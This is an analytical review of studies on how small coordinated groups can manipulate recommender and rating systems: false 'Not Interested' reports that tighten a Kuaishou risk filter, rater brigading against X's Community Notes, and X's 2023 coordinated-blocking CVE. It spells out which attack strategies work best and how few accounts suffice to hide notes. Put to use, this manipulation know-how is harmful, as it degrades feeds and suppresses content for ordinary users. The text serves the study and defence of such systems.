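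The table also shows that Theorem 1 and the corrected bound can greatly understate the effect of an attack, because they measure only how much of the limit the colluders are still using. In the attack on items scored 0.5, r is zero at the final threshold of 0.6, so Theorem 1 gives ordinary users a ceiling of α, the same as with no attack. But the threshold has risen from 0.4 to 0.6, and ordinary users have lost everything with a risk score between those values.

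### Who has to be in the calibration set

The colluders affect the threshold only if the platform calibrates on their records. De Toni and colleagues think this is likely. A platform that wants its guarantee to cover all its users has to calibrate on the full population, and some platforms let one person open dozens of accounts. The theory also assumes a fixed risk model, so it leaves out any effect false reports might have on its training.

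The bound depends on the group's share of the calibration set. Forty colluders are 1% of a population of about 4,000, but Kuaishou has more than 300 million daily users, according to De Toni and colleagues. If the platform drew 4,000 of them at random, an attacker would need about 3 million accounts to get 40 into the sample. The attacker would need the same number to reach 1% if the platform calibrated on everyone. A campaign of that size would be hard to organise and harder to hide. Fewer accounts would be enough on a small platform, or on a large one that set separate thresholds for small communities.

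Both bounds are also reliable only if ordinary users, including those who arrive after calibration, are exchangeable with one another. An attack could undermine this indirectly if the extra repeats prompt more reports, because future users would then no longer behave like those in the calibration records. Colluders could also undermine it by learning which ordinary users are in the calibration set and adapting their reports to them.

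### A promise kept at the users' expense

As long as the colluders report more than α, false reports make the platform filter more strictly than its promise to ordinary users requires, and never cause it to break that promise. In the example, ordinary users should see at most a quarter of the unwanted items, compared with three quarters under the original promise. A platform that judged the filter only by how many unwanted items ordinary users saw would record the attack as an improvement.

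The harm comes from the other items the filter removes. De Toni and colleagues aim to make recommendations as engaging as possible while keeping risk below the limit, but the threshold rule uses only the reports. It picks the lowest threshold that meets the limit, because a lower threshold is assumed to harm users less, and it doesn't limit how many wanted items the platform may remove in the process.

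The size of that sacrifice depends on the risk model. The 3,960 ordinary users have 79,200 places in their lists, of which about 158 hold unwanted items. With a perfect risk model, the platform could reduce that number to 20 by replacing 138 items, less than 0.2% of the total. If the model's scores were no better than random, the same reduction would require replacing about 87% of all items. Real models fall between these extremes. In the simulations, a group of 1% of users lowered ranking quality by up to 20%.

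### Small groups and weak signals

Researchers had already shown that small groups can greatly influence systems that learn from user data. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) introduced the theory of algorithmic collective action, in which people coordinate changes to their own data to steer a model. Hardt and colleagues had gig workers in mind, and regard such action as a legitimate pursuit of the group's interests rather than an attack.

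In their main example, a group adds an unusual signal to its members' CVs, such as a rare character, and also changes the label that the model learns to predict from them. The group succeeds if the trained model then gives its chosen label to any CV that carries the signal. Let β be the group's share of the data and ξ the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. Let Δ measure how strongly the ordinary data favour a different label for such CVs. For a model that makes the best possible predictions from its data, the success rate is at least

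1 − ((1 − β)/β) · ξ · Δ.

If one ordinary CV in 1,000 contains the signal and Δ is at its maximum of 1, a group of 1% succeeds at least 90% of the time. If only one in 10,000 contains it, a group of 0.1% does equally well. Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 CVs from a platform for freelancers, and fewer than 100 altered CVs were enough for near-perfect success. The group needed even fewer members when they weakened the competing signals by randomising some of the other labels.

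Honest reports are a weak signal in this sense because they are so rare on Kuaishou that 80 false reports can use up two thirds of the limit. If ordinary users reported 2% of items instead of 0.2%, a promise to cut reports by a quarter would set α at 1.5%. The same 40 colluders would then lower the limit only to about 1.4%, which requires a 30% cut in reports instead of the promised 25%. De Toni and colleagues make the same comparison with collective action to explain why small groups did so much damage in their simulations.

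The comparison does not hold for coordination. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to groups whose members make mistakes. In its CV experiments, a group of 0.25% with a 10% error rate did better than one twice as large with a 40% error rate. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) found that rival groups can also undermine each other's efforts. Two groups that each succeeded almost every time on their own could drop to a success rate of about 25% when they acted at the same time.

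The threshold rule adds false reports together, so they do not interfere with one another in this way. A colluder who reports the wrong video still uses up the limit for as long as that video stays in the list. If two rival fan groups reported each other's favourite singers, both would push the shared threshold up rather than cancel each other out, and everyone else would get a stricter filter.

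## Simulation: what other users lose in quality and novelty

False reports can make a platform filter more strictly than it promised, but the theorem on the shared risk limit does not quantify how much worse other people's feeds become. In 2026, De Toni and colleagues estimated this by simulating attacks on recorded data from Kuaishou. A few dozen colluders among about 4,000 users were enough to make recommendations much worse for everyone else. But the largest losses came when the colluders knew the platform's hidden risk scores and reported about fifty times as often as the average reporter.

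### What the filter costs without an attack

The filter lowers quality even when everyone reports honestly, and an attack can lower it further. In 2025, De Toni and colleagues compared two versions of the filter: removal, which only deletes videos, and replacement, which also adds repeated safe items.

Both versions met the target for unwanted videos, and removal usually cut more than it needed to. As the target rose, removal shortened the lists and nDCG dropped sharply. With replacement, nDCG still fell but stayed higher than with removal. Recall fell under both versions because both lose some new videos that the user would have enjoyed. If the platform promises no unwanted videos, removal leaves nothing to show, while replacement leaves only old videos, possibly fewer than 20, because each person has a limited number of safe videos to see again.

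Both scores fell as the target rose. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT, 2025) was therefore too generous when it wrote, in announcing the prize for this work, that the method reduces unwanted content "without compromising accuracy". Replacement makes the loss smaller, and a platform with a modest target might find the remaining loss acceptable.

### How the simulated attack works

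The attack study reuses the 2025 set-up, including the lists of 20 videos and the LightGCL risk model that De Toni and colleagues had already trained. It also keeps the 2025 division of the records, in which the team set aside repeated viewings and split the rest at random, with 70% for training the models, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing.

For each attack, De Toni and colleagues picked some calibration users at random to act as colluders, marked some of the videos these users had seen as "Not Interested", and recalculated the threshold. They then built new lists for the users outside the group and scored them on the test records. They ran each attack ten times. The groups started at 0.1% of users, or about four people, and every loss they report is for a group of 1% or less. For the quality results, the platform promised to cut unwanted videos by 25%.

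The attacked and unattacked versions differ only in the threshold, so the simulation isolates the threshold's effect. LightGCL is not trained on reports, but if a platform trained its risk model on them, attackers would have a second way to influence the filter.

In most of the attacks, colluders reported 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the videos they saw. De Toni and colleagues stopped at 10% because a platform would probably notice and remove anyone who reported much more. Even 10% would stand out on Kuaishou, where only 4% of users who reported any videos reported 1% or more of the videos they watched.

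The lowest reporting rate, 0.1%, is hard to interpret because the formula rounds up to a whole video, so a colluder who saw fewer than 1,000 videos still reports one. The experimental data contain roughly 530 viewings per user, so one report is about 0.2% of them, close to the real average among people who report. But if the rate applies only to the calibration records, where a typical colluder has about 80 viewings, one report would be more than 1%, and the 0.1% and 1% settings would often produce the same attack.

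### Five ways to choose what to report

De Toni and colleagues tested five strategies, four of which use nothing that the platform hides from its users.

| Strategy | What colluders report | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | The videos with the lowest risk scores | The platform's hidden scores |
| Most liked | The videos with the most likes | Like counts |
| Top ranked | The videos highest in their own feeds | The order of the feed |
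| One tag | Every video with a chosen tag | Tags |
| Random | Videos picked by chance | Nothing |

The lowest-risk strategy targets low-risk videos because reports on them keep counting as the filter tightens. The most-liked and top-ranked strategies are meant to have the same effect without access to the risk scores. Popular videos may be less likely to annoy people, in which case the risk model should give them low scores. Top-ranked videos are the most likely to appear in a colluder's list of 20, and a report adds to that colluder's risk only if the video appears there.

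The tag strategy represents a group that wants to make a whole topic less visible, and De Toni and colleagues tested separately whether such a group could succeed. They used the three most common tags in the data. The tags identify topics only by number. Colluders report every video with the chosen tag, so this strategy has no fixed reporting rate. For one of the three tags, colluders reported about 10% of the videos they saw.

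### Why low-risk reports keep the pressure on

De Toni and colleagues first measured the share of the colluders' own lists made up of reported videos as the threshold rose. In a group of 1%, the lowest-risk strategy kept this share highest at every reporting rate, including 0.1%. The tag strategy needed roughly a hundred times as many reports to do about as well as the lowest-risk strategy did at the 0.1% rate.

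With the same number of reports, the most-liked and top-ranked strategies produced only about a tenth of the risk that the lowest-risk strategy did, little better than random reporting. A highly ranked video does not necessarily have a low risk score, so the filter may remove it early. Likes were also a poor guide to risk, although they worked somewhat better than rank or chance at the two lower reporting rates. The differences narrowed when colluders reported 10% of what they saw, because with that many reports, some were bound to fall on videos that stayed in the list.

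A tighter filter can even increase the share of a colluder's list that consists of reported videos. Suppose a colluder has 100 candidate videos and reports the ten with the lowest risk scores. If rank is unrelated to risk, about two of the ten will make the list of 20, for a risk of 10%. The platform then tightens the filter, removing the 50 riskiest candidates. All ten reported videos remain, and about four of them now make the list, which doubles the colluder's risk to 20%. Repeated safe items compete for the same places and weaken this effect, but they do not rule it out. The original guarantee assumes that a stricter filter never raises anyone's risk, so an attack like this could violate that assumption as well as use up the limit.

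All five strategies continued to have an effect until λ reached about 0.75. At that threshold, the system keeps a video only if its risk score is 0.25 or lower. Risk scores are not literal probabilities, and they can be much higher than the rate at which people report videos, which is about 0.2%. Two groups of videos with about that reporting rate had average scores of 0.60 and 0.58. If other videos have similar scores, a threshold of 0.75 removes nearly everything new.

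### Guessing the hidden scores

Outsiders cannot normally see risk scores, so De Toni and colleagues treat the lowest-risk strategy as a worst case. They note that earlier researchers copied a recommender by studying its output, without access to its training data. An organised group might do the same with a risk model. This would be harder in one respect, because a recommender's output is the feed itself, while outsiders can see only which videos the risk filter may have removed, and a video may be missing for many other reasons.

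Colluders might also guess which videos have low risk scores. LightGCL learns from what people watch, so it presumably gives low scores to videos that resemble a person's usual viewing. Colluders could report the videos they would normally enjoy most. De Toni and colleagues did not test this, and the weak results for top-ranked videos suggest that it might not work well.

Likes could be a better guide to risk scores on other platforms. The risk model in these experiments learned only from records of who watched what, with no information about the videos themselves. De Toni and colleagues expect that a model with more information would give popular videos lower scores, which would bring the most-liked strategy closer to the worst case. If they are right, improving a platform's risk model could make its scores easier to guess.

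### How much quality other users lose

To compare groups of different sizes, De Toni and colleagues divide each loss by the group's share of the calibration set:

Reduction(β) = (m(0) − m(β)) / β.

Here m(0) is the nDCG or Recall of ordinary users with the filter on and no attack, and m(β) is the same score under attack. If a group of 1% of users lowers nDCG by 0.01, the reduction is 1, which De Toni and colleagues treat as proportionate to the group's size. A reduction of 20 for the same group means nDCG fell by 20 × 0.01, or 0.20.

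Dividing a loss by the share of videos reported can make a small loss look large when that share is very small. When about four colluders used the lowest-risk strategy and reported 0.1% of their videos, the normalized reductions were up to 5 for nDCG and 20 for Recall. On the ordinary scale from 0 to 1, these are losses of 0.005 and 0.02. The table converts the study's main examples to the ordinary scale.

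| Strategy | Group share | Reporting rate | Fall in nDCG | Fall in Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.1% (about 4 people) | 0.1% | Up to 0.005 | Up to 0.02 |
| Most liked | 0.2% (about 8 people) | 10% | About 0.02 | About 0.10 |
| Lowest risk | 0.2% (about 8 people) | 10% | About 0.10 | About 0.60 |

De Toni and colleagues report that groups of 0.2% reduce nDCG by 2% and Recall by 10% with the most-liked strategy, and by 10% and 60% with the lowest-risk strategy. These percentages appear to be absolute drops in the score, so that 10% means a loss of 0.10, because the formula never divides by the original score. The reductions in the study roughly agree with this reading. For the lowest-risk strategy, they reach up to 40 for nDCG and 300 for Recall. Multiplying by 0.002 gives 0.08, close to the stated 10%, and exactly 0.60. The relative losses would then be larger than the percentages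 suggest. If nDCG was 0.5 before the attack, for example, losing 0.10 would cut it by a fifth.

The reported Recall loss of 0.60 is probably too high. In the 2025 charts, the Recall scale runs only to about 0.6, so a loss that large would leave ordinary users with almost no relevant new videos. It also fits poorly with the study's own test of personal thresholds. When the group was five times as large, giving each user a separate threshold raised Recall by about 0.4, even though this removed nearly all the repeats. The reduction of 300 may have come from the smallest group, for which it would mean a loss of 0.30, and De Toni and colleagues may then have multiplied the 300 by a share of 0.2% to get 0.60. Alternatively, the 60% might be a relative loss. Under either explanation, Recall still fell a long way.

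The study's main result is that a group of 1% of users can lower nDCG by up to 20%. By the same formula, this is a loss of 0.20 points, or 40% of a starting score of 0.5. The lowest-risk strategy must have caused this loss, because the others reached an nDCG reduction of at most 10, which would be a loss of 0.10 points for a group of that size. Even those losses required colluders to report 10% of what they saw. At the lowest reporting rate, groups that relied on likes, rank or chance did little damage.

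De Toni and colleagues argue that even small losses can matter commercially. They cite eBay, where revenue rose 6% when the click rate on recommendations rose 2% to 3%. The comparison is loose because eBay measured what real shoppers did, and a 0.02 loss in nDCG on old records has no known equivalent in clicks.

Some coordinated groups do less damage than this to other people's recommendations. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024), Baumann and Mendler-Dünner studied fans who promote a song by changing where it appears in their playlists. Other users' recommendations stayed largely the same. Even when a group controlled more than 3% of playlists, the loss was equivalent to the promoted song displacing a relevant one in less than 15% of the cases where the system recommended the promoted song. The fans' changes affected how the model treated one song, whereas false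 reports move a threshold that applies to every video, so ordinary users can lose recommendations unrelated to what the group reported.

### Feeds full of old videos

Much of the lost quality comes from replacing filtered videos with safe ones that users have already seen. When 1% of users followed the lowest-risk strategy and reported 10% of their videos, up to 80% of the videos recommended to ordinary users were repeats (16 in a full list of 20). By comparison, repeats made up only 2.6% of what people watched on Kuaishou.

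The same users saw far fewer unwanted videos, as the theorem predicts. Whether this trade-off would be worthwhile depends on how much people mind repeats. De Toni and colleagues point out that people often return to things they have already watched or heard, and that platforms regularly bring back old or unfinished items. But they warn that too many repeats leave little room for discovery.

In 2025, De Toni and colleagues looked at videos in the Kuaishou records that people saw twice and never reported. People watched these for an average of 2.7 seconds the first time and 10.5 seconds the second time. This increase is weak evidence that people enjoy seeing a video again, because at least three quarters of the first viewings lasted 1.4 seconds or less. For many of these videos, the second showing was the first time the person had watched properly.

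It is even less informative about a feed in which most videos are repeats. Someone may be happy to see an old favourite once every few dozen videos and still give up on an app that shows sixteen old videos in a row. People also choose many of their repeats, for example when they play a favourite song. The filter brings back videos because the user didn't report them, which is a much weaker sign of enjoyment. In the main 2025 experiments, a video was eligible to return if the user had watched any part of it, even if they swiped it away after a second.

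Music listeners would probably mind heavy repetition less, but *From reproducible evidence to safer and more useful recommendations* mentions no attack in its summary of the extended 2025 paper, which tests the filter on music. The 80% figure therefore applies only to short videos, where users are likely to mind repetition most.

De Toni and colleagues suggest that a platform could also fill the empty slots with videos the user has liked or saved to watch later, or with lists that a community has put together. Saved videos would be especially useful because the user may not have seen them yet. The platform would have to check that people rarely report the replacement videos, as De Toni and colleagues did for repeats, since the guarantee depends on them being safe.

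### Losses that the scoring may create

The experiments may exaggerate how much Recall falls. De Toni and colleagues removed every test video from the pool of repeats so that the system could not recommend a video taken from the records used to score it. But if only test videos count as relevant, a repeat can never improve Recall, however much the user would enjoy it.

Suppose a user has ten relevant videos in the test records and six of them appear in the unattacked list, for a Recall of 0.6. After the attack, 16 of the 20 slots hold repeats, which don't count toward Recall whether or not the user likes them. The other four slots can hold at most four relevant videos, so Recall cannot be higher than 0.4.

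It is unclear from either study's description of its scores whether a repeat can count as relevant. In the 2025 results, replacement protected nDCG much better than removal did, while Recall fell under both. We would expect this if repeats counted towards nDCG but not Recall, although other explanations are possible. De Toni and colleagues have published the code and data for the 2025 experiments, so other researchers could settle the question by scoring new and repeated videos separately.

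Even if the scoring works this way, the Recall result still shows how many relevant new videos people miss, which matters on an app that people open to find something new. But it cannot show how much less they enjoy their feeds overall.

The treatment of repeats may distort nDCG too. The ranker orders new videos by how much of each one it expects the user to watch, but repeats keep the watch time from the first showing. De Toni and colleagues acknowledge that this may not reflect the user's interest the second time. The old watch time could be too high, since a user who watched a joke to the end may not want to hear it again, or too low, since one who skipped a video on a busy morning may enjoy it in the evening. If the old watch times are too high, repeats will also displace new videos that passed the filter, and the feed will become more repetitive than the threshold requires.

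### What a live trial might find

The data limit how far the results apply. They come from a single app over one month in 2022. They are also split by viewing rather than by person, so the same person can appear in both the calibration and the test records. The simulation therefore shows what happens to existing users, not to new ones.

The simulated colluders are also unlike most real groups. De Toni and colleagues chose ordinary users at random and changed what they reported, so each colluder had a normal viewing history and tastes unrelated to the others'. Members of a real fan group would probably watch similar videos, and someone who ran dozens of accounts would have to build a viewing history on each one. Real colluders would also make mistakes and lose interest. But a committed group could watch how feeds changed and adjust its reports, which the simulated colluders never did.

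The filter's design would probably increase repetition in a live trial too, but the increase might be much smaller than in the simulation. A recommendation can be scored in a simulation only if there is a record of how the user reacted to the video. If the experiments drew each list from the few dozen test videos with such a record, the filter would quickly have run out of new ones. Such a small pool would also help explain how Recall could reach about 0.6 with a catalogue of more than 117,000 videos. A live platform has far more videos available. The Kuaishou sample alone contains 10 million different videos, so a filter that removed 99% of them would still leave 100,000.

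Some loss of nDCG would probably remain as well, since a stricter filter removes some videos that people want. Its size would depend on the ranker, and De Toni and colleagues used a simple one to isolate the effect of the filter. A better ranker might find good substitutes among the remaining videos, but it could also lose more quality if the filter removed its best choices. The loss of Recall is the hardest to predict, because part of it may come from the scoring.

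A trial could also reveal effects that build up over time. The attack study calculates a new threshold once and scores the resulting lists, but people on a real platform would react to those lists, and their reactions would shape the next ones. Some simulations already include this feedback. *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, for example, uses automated accounts to test ways of avoiding harmful posts over 30 rounds of recommendations. A similar test of the report-based filter could show whether people run out of old videos they still want to watch, and whether boredom leads them to report more.

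Researchers could measure most of these losses without real attackers. A platform could calculate the threshold that an attack would produce, apply it to the feeds of a random group of volunteers, and compare their watch time and return visits with those of volunteers on the normal threshold. De Toni and colleagues suggest live studies that use browser extensions, which would let researchers change what volunteers see without the platform's help. But Kuaishou and TikTok users mostly watch on their phones, so a study of short videos would probably need a purpose-built app or the platform's cooperation.

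## Simulation: whether false reports can bury chosen content

People who organise mass reporting usually want less of one creator or topic, and making the filter stricter for everyone is an imprecise way to achieve that. De Toni and colleagues therefore tested in 2026 whether colluders could reduce a topic's exposure by reporting its videos. Reporting those videos reduced the topic's exposure no more than reporting random videos did. This is consistent with how the shared threshold works, but the result doesn't cover platforms that also train their models on reports. Colluders can target specific content much more easily in systems that score each item separately.

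### Reporting a single tag

De Toni and colleagues simulated two kinds of attack on the Kuaishou records. In one, colluders reported every video with tag 34, one of the three most common tags, which came to about 10% of the videos they saw. In the other, they reported the same share of videos at random. The colluders made up 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the calibration users, about 4 to 40 people. The tag's exposure in ordinary users' top 20 did not differ appreciably between the two attacks at any group size.

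This is because the platform sets the threshold according to how many of the videos in their lists colluders report, regardless of topic. Two videos with a risk score of 0.3 get the same treatment, even if colluders reported one forty times and nobody reported the other. Reporting low-risk videos raises the threshold further, but the higher threshold applies to every topic.

### What the comparison leaves open

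Random reporting is also an attack, so similar results from the two attacks do not show that the tag kept its exposure. De Toni and colleagues describe both attacks as reducing it by similar amounts, but they plot only the difference between them. Colluders who wanted strangers to see less of tag 34 may well have succeeded and also made many other videos harder to find. A fuller test would compare the tag's exposure during the attack with its exposure beforehand and with that of other tags during the same attack.

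The result for one common tag may also not hold for others. Suppose a platform has three topics, and the risk model gives every video in a topic the same score: 0.7 for wrestling, 0.5 for cooking and 0.3 for chess. A threshold of 0.4 already filters out wrestling.

In one case, a group reports cooking videos because it dislikes cooking. If its reports use up enough of the risk limit, the threshold rises to just above 0.5, cooking disappears, and the reports stop counting. Chess is unaffected, so the attack looks precisely targeted. A group that dislikes chess has to push the threshold above 0.7, which also removes cooking and everything else the model considers riskier than chess.

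Real scores vary within each topic and from user to user, so no attack would be this clear-cut. Still, the example suggests that a topic's risk scores determine how much other content a group has to remove to bury that topic. The experiment on tag 34 does not measure this, because it tracks the exposure of only one tag.

Repeated safe items also make the exposure measure harder to interpret, because some of them will have the tag and the measure appears to count old and new videos alike. A topic could therefore keep much of its exposure through repeats while new videos about it reached almost nobody.

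### Unequal losses with no attackers

In an appendix, De Toni and colleagues show that the filter can affect topics very differently even when everyone reports honestly. They compared two groups of videos, numbered 54 and 23, that users were about equally likely to report (roughly 0.2% of the time). When the platform promised to cut unwanted videos by half, group 54 kept about the same exposure, while group 23 lost nearly 30%.

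| | Group 54 | Group 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of videos | 957 | 1,682 |
| Chance that a user reports a video | About 0.2% | About 0.2% |
| Average risk score | 0.604 | 0.576 |
| Change in exposure at a 50% target | Roughly stable | Down nearly 30% |

De Toni and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how the risk model scores the two groups. The group that lost more has the lower average score, so the averages alone cannot explain the gap, but the spread of scores could. Suppose every video in one group scores 0.60, while half the videos in another score 0.45 and the other half score 0.70. The second group's average is lower, at 0.575, but a filter that removes everything above 0.65 takes half of its videos and none of the first group's. The ranker also matters, because a group loses exposure only when the filter removes videos that would have made someone's top 20.

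Many groups of videos lost similar amounts of exposure, so the gap between this pair is possible but not typical. De Toni and colleagues expect such gaps to shrink as risk models improve.

They did not combine this experiment with an attack, but together the two results suggest how false reports could hurt some topics more than others. Under attack, a platform that promised a 25% cut could filter as if it had promised 50% or more, and videos like those in group 23 would then lose far more exposure than videos like those in group 54. If this inference is right, a stricter threshold does most harm to videos that the risk model already scores as risky, whether or not users dislike them. Colluders could not choose which topics suffered, but a group whose target already had high scores would get what it wanted with fairly little effort.

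### If the platform trains on the reports

The attack study changed only the threshold. Nobody has tested retraining this system's risk model, which is the obvious way for false reports to single out a topic.

False reports would make little difference with LightGCL, which does not use negative feedback. SiReN and SIGFormer, two of the models that De Toni and colleagues compared in 2025, do use it. SiReN learns from two separate networks of users and videos, one for positive reactions and one for negative ones. SIGFormer uses both kinds of reaction in a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Both models had to replace more videos than LightGCL to cut unwanted content by the same amount.

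With such models, colluders would have an advantage because honest reports are rare. Suppose 40 of 4,000 users are colluders, and each user sees 1,000 videos, 100 of which have tag 34. The colluders report all of their tagged videos, and ordinary users report 0.2% of theirs.

| | Reports on tag 34 |
|---|---|
| From 40 colluders | 4,000 |
| From 3,960 ordinary users | About 790 |

Five of every six reports on the tag would be false. Across all users, the tag's reporting rate would appear to be 1.2%, six times the honest rate. A model trained on these records could learn to predict that people dislike the tag and raise its risk scores.

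How far this would spread is hard to predict. The risk model estimates risk separately for each user, so the false reports might raise scores mainly for people whose viewing resembles the colluders'. Ordinary users also watch and like many videos with the tag, which gives a model that learns from those reactions plenty of data that contradicts the false reports.

Retraining could also spare other topics. Once the model gave the tagged videos high risk scores, even a mild filter would remove them from the colluders' lists, and the colluders' reports would no longer push the threshold up. The attack would then do less general damage and serve the colluders' aim better. The platform would still keep its promise about unwanted videos, even though its risk model was distorted.

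### Promoting one song through retraining

Research on other recommenders shows that a small group can change how often a platform recommends a single item when the platform trains on the group's data. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated fans added the same song to every playlist they controlled. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner then took a model that the streaming service Deezer had used for its recommendations and trained it on a large set of Spotify playlists, including the altered ones.

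The fans' success depended on where they put the song in each playlist. Adding it at the end or at a random position achieved little. Small groups did best by placing it right after the playlist's least common song. Nearly half of the songs in the dataset appear only once, so there is almost no other evidence of what should follow them, and one altered playlist can be enough for the model to learn the connection.

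With as few as 60 playlists, the song's share of recommendations rose to as much as 25 times the group's share of the training data. At that rate, a group with 0.01% of the playlists would get its song into 0.25% of other people's recommendation lists. The attack in *IndirectAD* (2025) also raised a chosen item's exposure when attackers controlled only 0.05% of users, in tests on four public datasets and three recommender models.

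Both studies examined promoting an item, and burying one may be harder. The fans' song started with no recommendations and needed only a few openings to be recommended, whereas a popular topic has many viewers whose behaviour counts in its favour. But if a risk model learns mainly from reports, the colluders have to outweigh only the honest reports, which are as rare as the obscure songs the fans promoted.

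### Community Notes scores each item separately

A platform can also make targeting possible by giving each item its own score based on users' ratings, even if it doesn't train a complicated model. The best-studied example is Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts. Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

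The core of the system predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

The term μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The product f_u · f_n is large when the rater's viewpoint matches the note's, so it accounts for support that comes from taking sides. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's own helpfulness score. X's basic rule is to publish a note if i_n reaches 0.40 and the note's viewpoint is not too extreme. False ratings of a note lower that note's score, whereas false reports to the risk-controlling recommender raise a threshold that applies to every video.

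Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how well X's Community Notes system resists a coordinated group of raters in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They ran X's published code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters on 20,000 notes. The coordinated raters gave low ratings to helpful notes that favoured one side, such as a particular party, and rated everything else honestly.

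Even without coordinated raters, the algorithm failed to publish 30% to 40% of helpful notes. When coordinated raters made up about 5% of the total, the targeted notes began to do worse than the others. At about 20%, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes on the targeted side, while notes on the other side were unaffected. The share of coordinated raters needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and whether they preferred to rate notes from their own side or the other.

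Community Notes ignores raters who disagree too often with its final decisions. In the simulation, this filter removed most of the coordinated raters while they were few, but most of the people it removed were honest. The filter stopped working once the coordinated group was large enough to change the decisions.

### How few accounts it takes to hide a note

An attacker targeting a single note on X would not need a fifth of all raters, which would be an enormous group. In the simulation by Truong and colleagues, each note received an average of 92 ratings, and the coordinated raters were spread at random across the notes. A 20% share comes to about 18 coordinated ratings per note. Real raters can choose what to rate, so 18 coordinated raters could all rate the same note.

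Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, counted how many accounts it would take to change the status of real notes. The study used a reconstruction of X's core scoring system and drew 10,000 published notes for attackers to hide and 10,000 pending notes for them to promote. It also tested an additional publication rule designed to get more good notes published sooner. These are the results for established accounts:

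| Accounts, at most | Core system: published notes hidden | Core system: pending notes promoted | With the added rule: published notes hidden | With the added rule: pending notes promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4% | 0.2% | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 39.9% | 0.5% | 18.3% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 4.0% | 52.5% | 17.7% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 18.3% | 78.7% | 48.0% |
| 20 | 92.6% | 66.5% | 91.8% | 69.3% |

With the core system alone, one account could hide almost a quarter of published notes, while five accounts could promote only 4% of pending notes. Even one new account could hide 13.6% of published notes.

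Hiding a note is easier than promoting one, partly because many published notes score only just above the cut-off of 0.40. In one version of the reconstruction, the median score of notes that X had published was 0.416. Promotion is harder because the formula pulls every score towards zero, as if each note began with about nine "unhelpful" ratings. This protects X from publishing a bad note because of a few favourable ratings, but it also leaves good notes only slightly above the cut-off.

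The added rule publishes a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for five notes that X published earlier, and if it passes some further checks. As a safety margin, the note must still qualify after one more opposing rating of the maximum weight. With the rule in place, a single account could hide 5.6% of notes instead of 24.4%. The protection weakens quickly as the group grows, and the rule makes little difference against ten accounts.

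The margin also excludes many notes. With it, the rule would publish about 36,000 notes that X had not, compared with about 139,000 without it, although the excluded notes would be of lower average quality. A margin of two ratings would reduce the number to about 8,600. The rule also makes promotion easier because it gives notes a second way to qualify. Laprevotte tested another margin that requires a note to qualify even without one of its supporting ratings. This reduced the share of notes that five accounts could promote from 17.7% to 11.9%, but it raised the share that one account could hide from 5.6% to 8.3%.

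These figures probably differ from what an attacker would achieve on X today, because the reconstruction approves only about 60% of the notes that X's core system published and omits several of X's checks. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Gaming Consensus*, that a handful of hostile ratings could push many published notes below the cut-off. They too warn against applying results for the core system directly to the live one. Several of them work on Community Notes at X. X has since added a check based on ratings from people it asks to rate a note. As they describe it, the check blocks notes that look better than they should, so it would do more against false promotion than against burial.

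### Which designs let a group choose its target

These systems differ mainly in whether a false report stays attached to the item it concerns. In Community Notes, the report affects that note's score, and in a retrained recommender, it affects what the model learns about that item. The shared threshold does not preserve this link, so false reports cannot single out one topic, but they also harm every other topic whose videos have similar or higher risk scores.

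Where the link exists, the number of people an attack needs depends on how much honest evidence the item has and how close it is to a cut-off. A note with a score of 0.416 can disappear after one hostile rating, and a song can gain recommendations from a few playlists if hardly anyone else has used the same neighbouring songs. A new creator with a few dozen viewers might therefore be much easier to bury than a popular topic such as tag 34.

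A platform could easily have both weaknesses by using reports to set a shared threshold and to train its risk model. Colluders could then first make everyone's filter stricter and, after the next round of training, bury their chosen topic. Researchers could test this with the existing data by adding false reports on one tag, retraining SiReN or SIGFormer, and comparing the tag's exposure with its exposure before the attack and with that of other tags. They should include both rare and common tags, since a rare tag has fewer honest reactions to outweigh the false reports.

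## X's ranking code and coordinated blocking

False reports can single out a target when a platform keeps a separate score for that target. In 2023, X (then Twitter) published code in which each account had a reputation score that fell when other users unfollowed, muted, blocked or reported it. A security researcher warned that groups could exploit this, and the company answered that it had designed the system that way. No published measurement establishes how much damage a group could do. X has since replaced its ranking system, and false reports would now have to work mainly by changing what a model learns.

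On X, blocks, mutes and unfollows are negative feedback, while a "report" is a violation report.

### The 2023 vulnerability record

Twitter put much of its recommendation code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, on 31 March 2023. Federico Andres Lois, a researcher, raised the problem of coordinated blocking there in a public post, issue number 1386. *Twitter 'Shadow Ban' Flaw Receives Official CVE Number* (Constantinescu, 2023) quotes Lois's warning that the code "allows for coordinated hurting of account reputation without recourse" and that global penalties "are prone to be gamed". A global penalty lowers an account's standing with every viewer, including people who have never reacted to the account. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (mjtsai, 2023) lists five signals that could trigger the penalty in Twitter's code: blocks, mutes, abuse reports, spam reports and unfollows.

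On 3 April, the problem got an entry in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. NVD's *CVE-2023-29218*, the copy in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes groups lowering an account's reputation score through coordinated negative signals, "as exploited in the wild in March and April 2023". On 2 June, MITRE marked the entry as disputed and added the company's reply that the effect of these signals on ranking is "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability".

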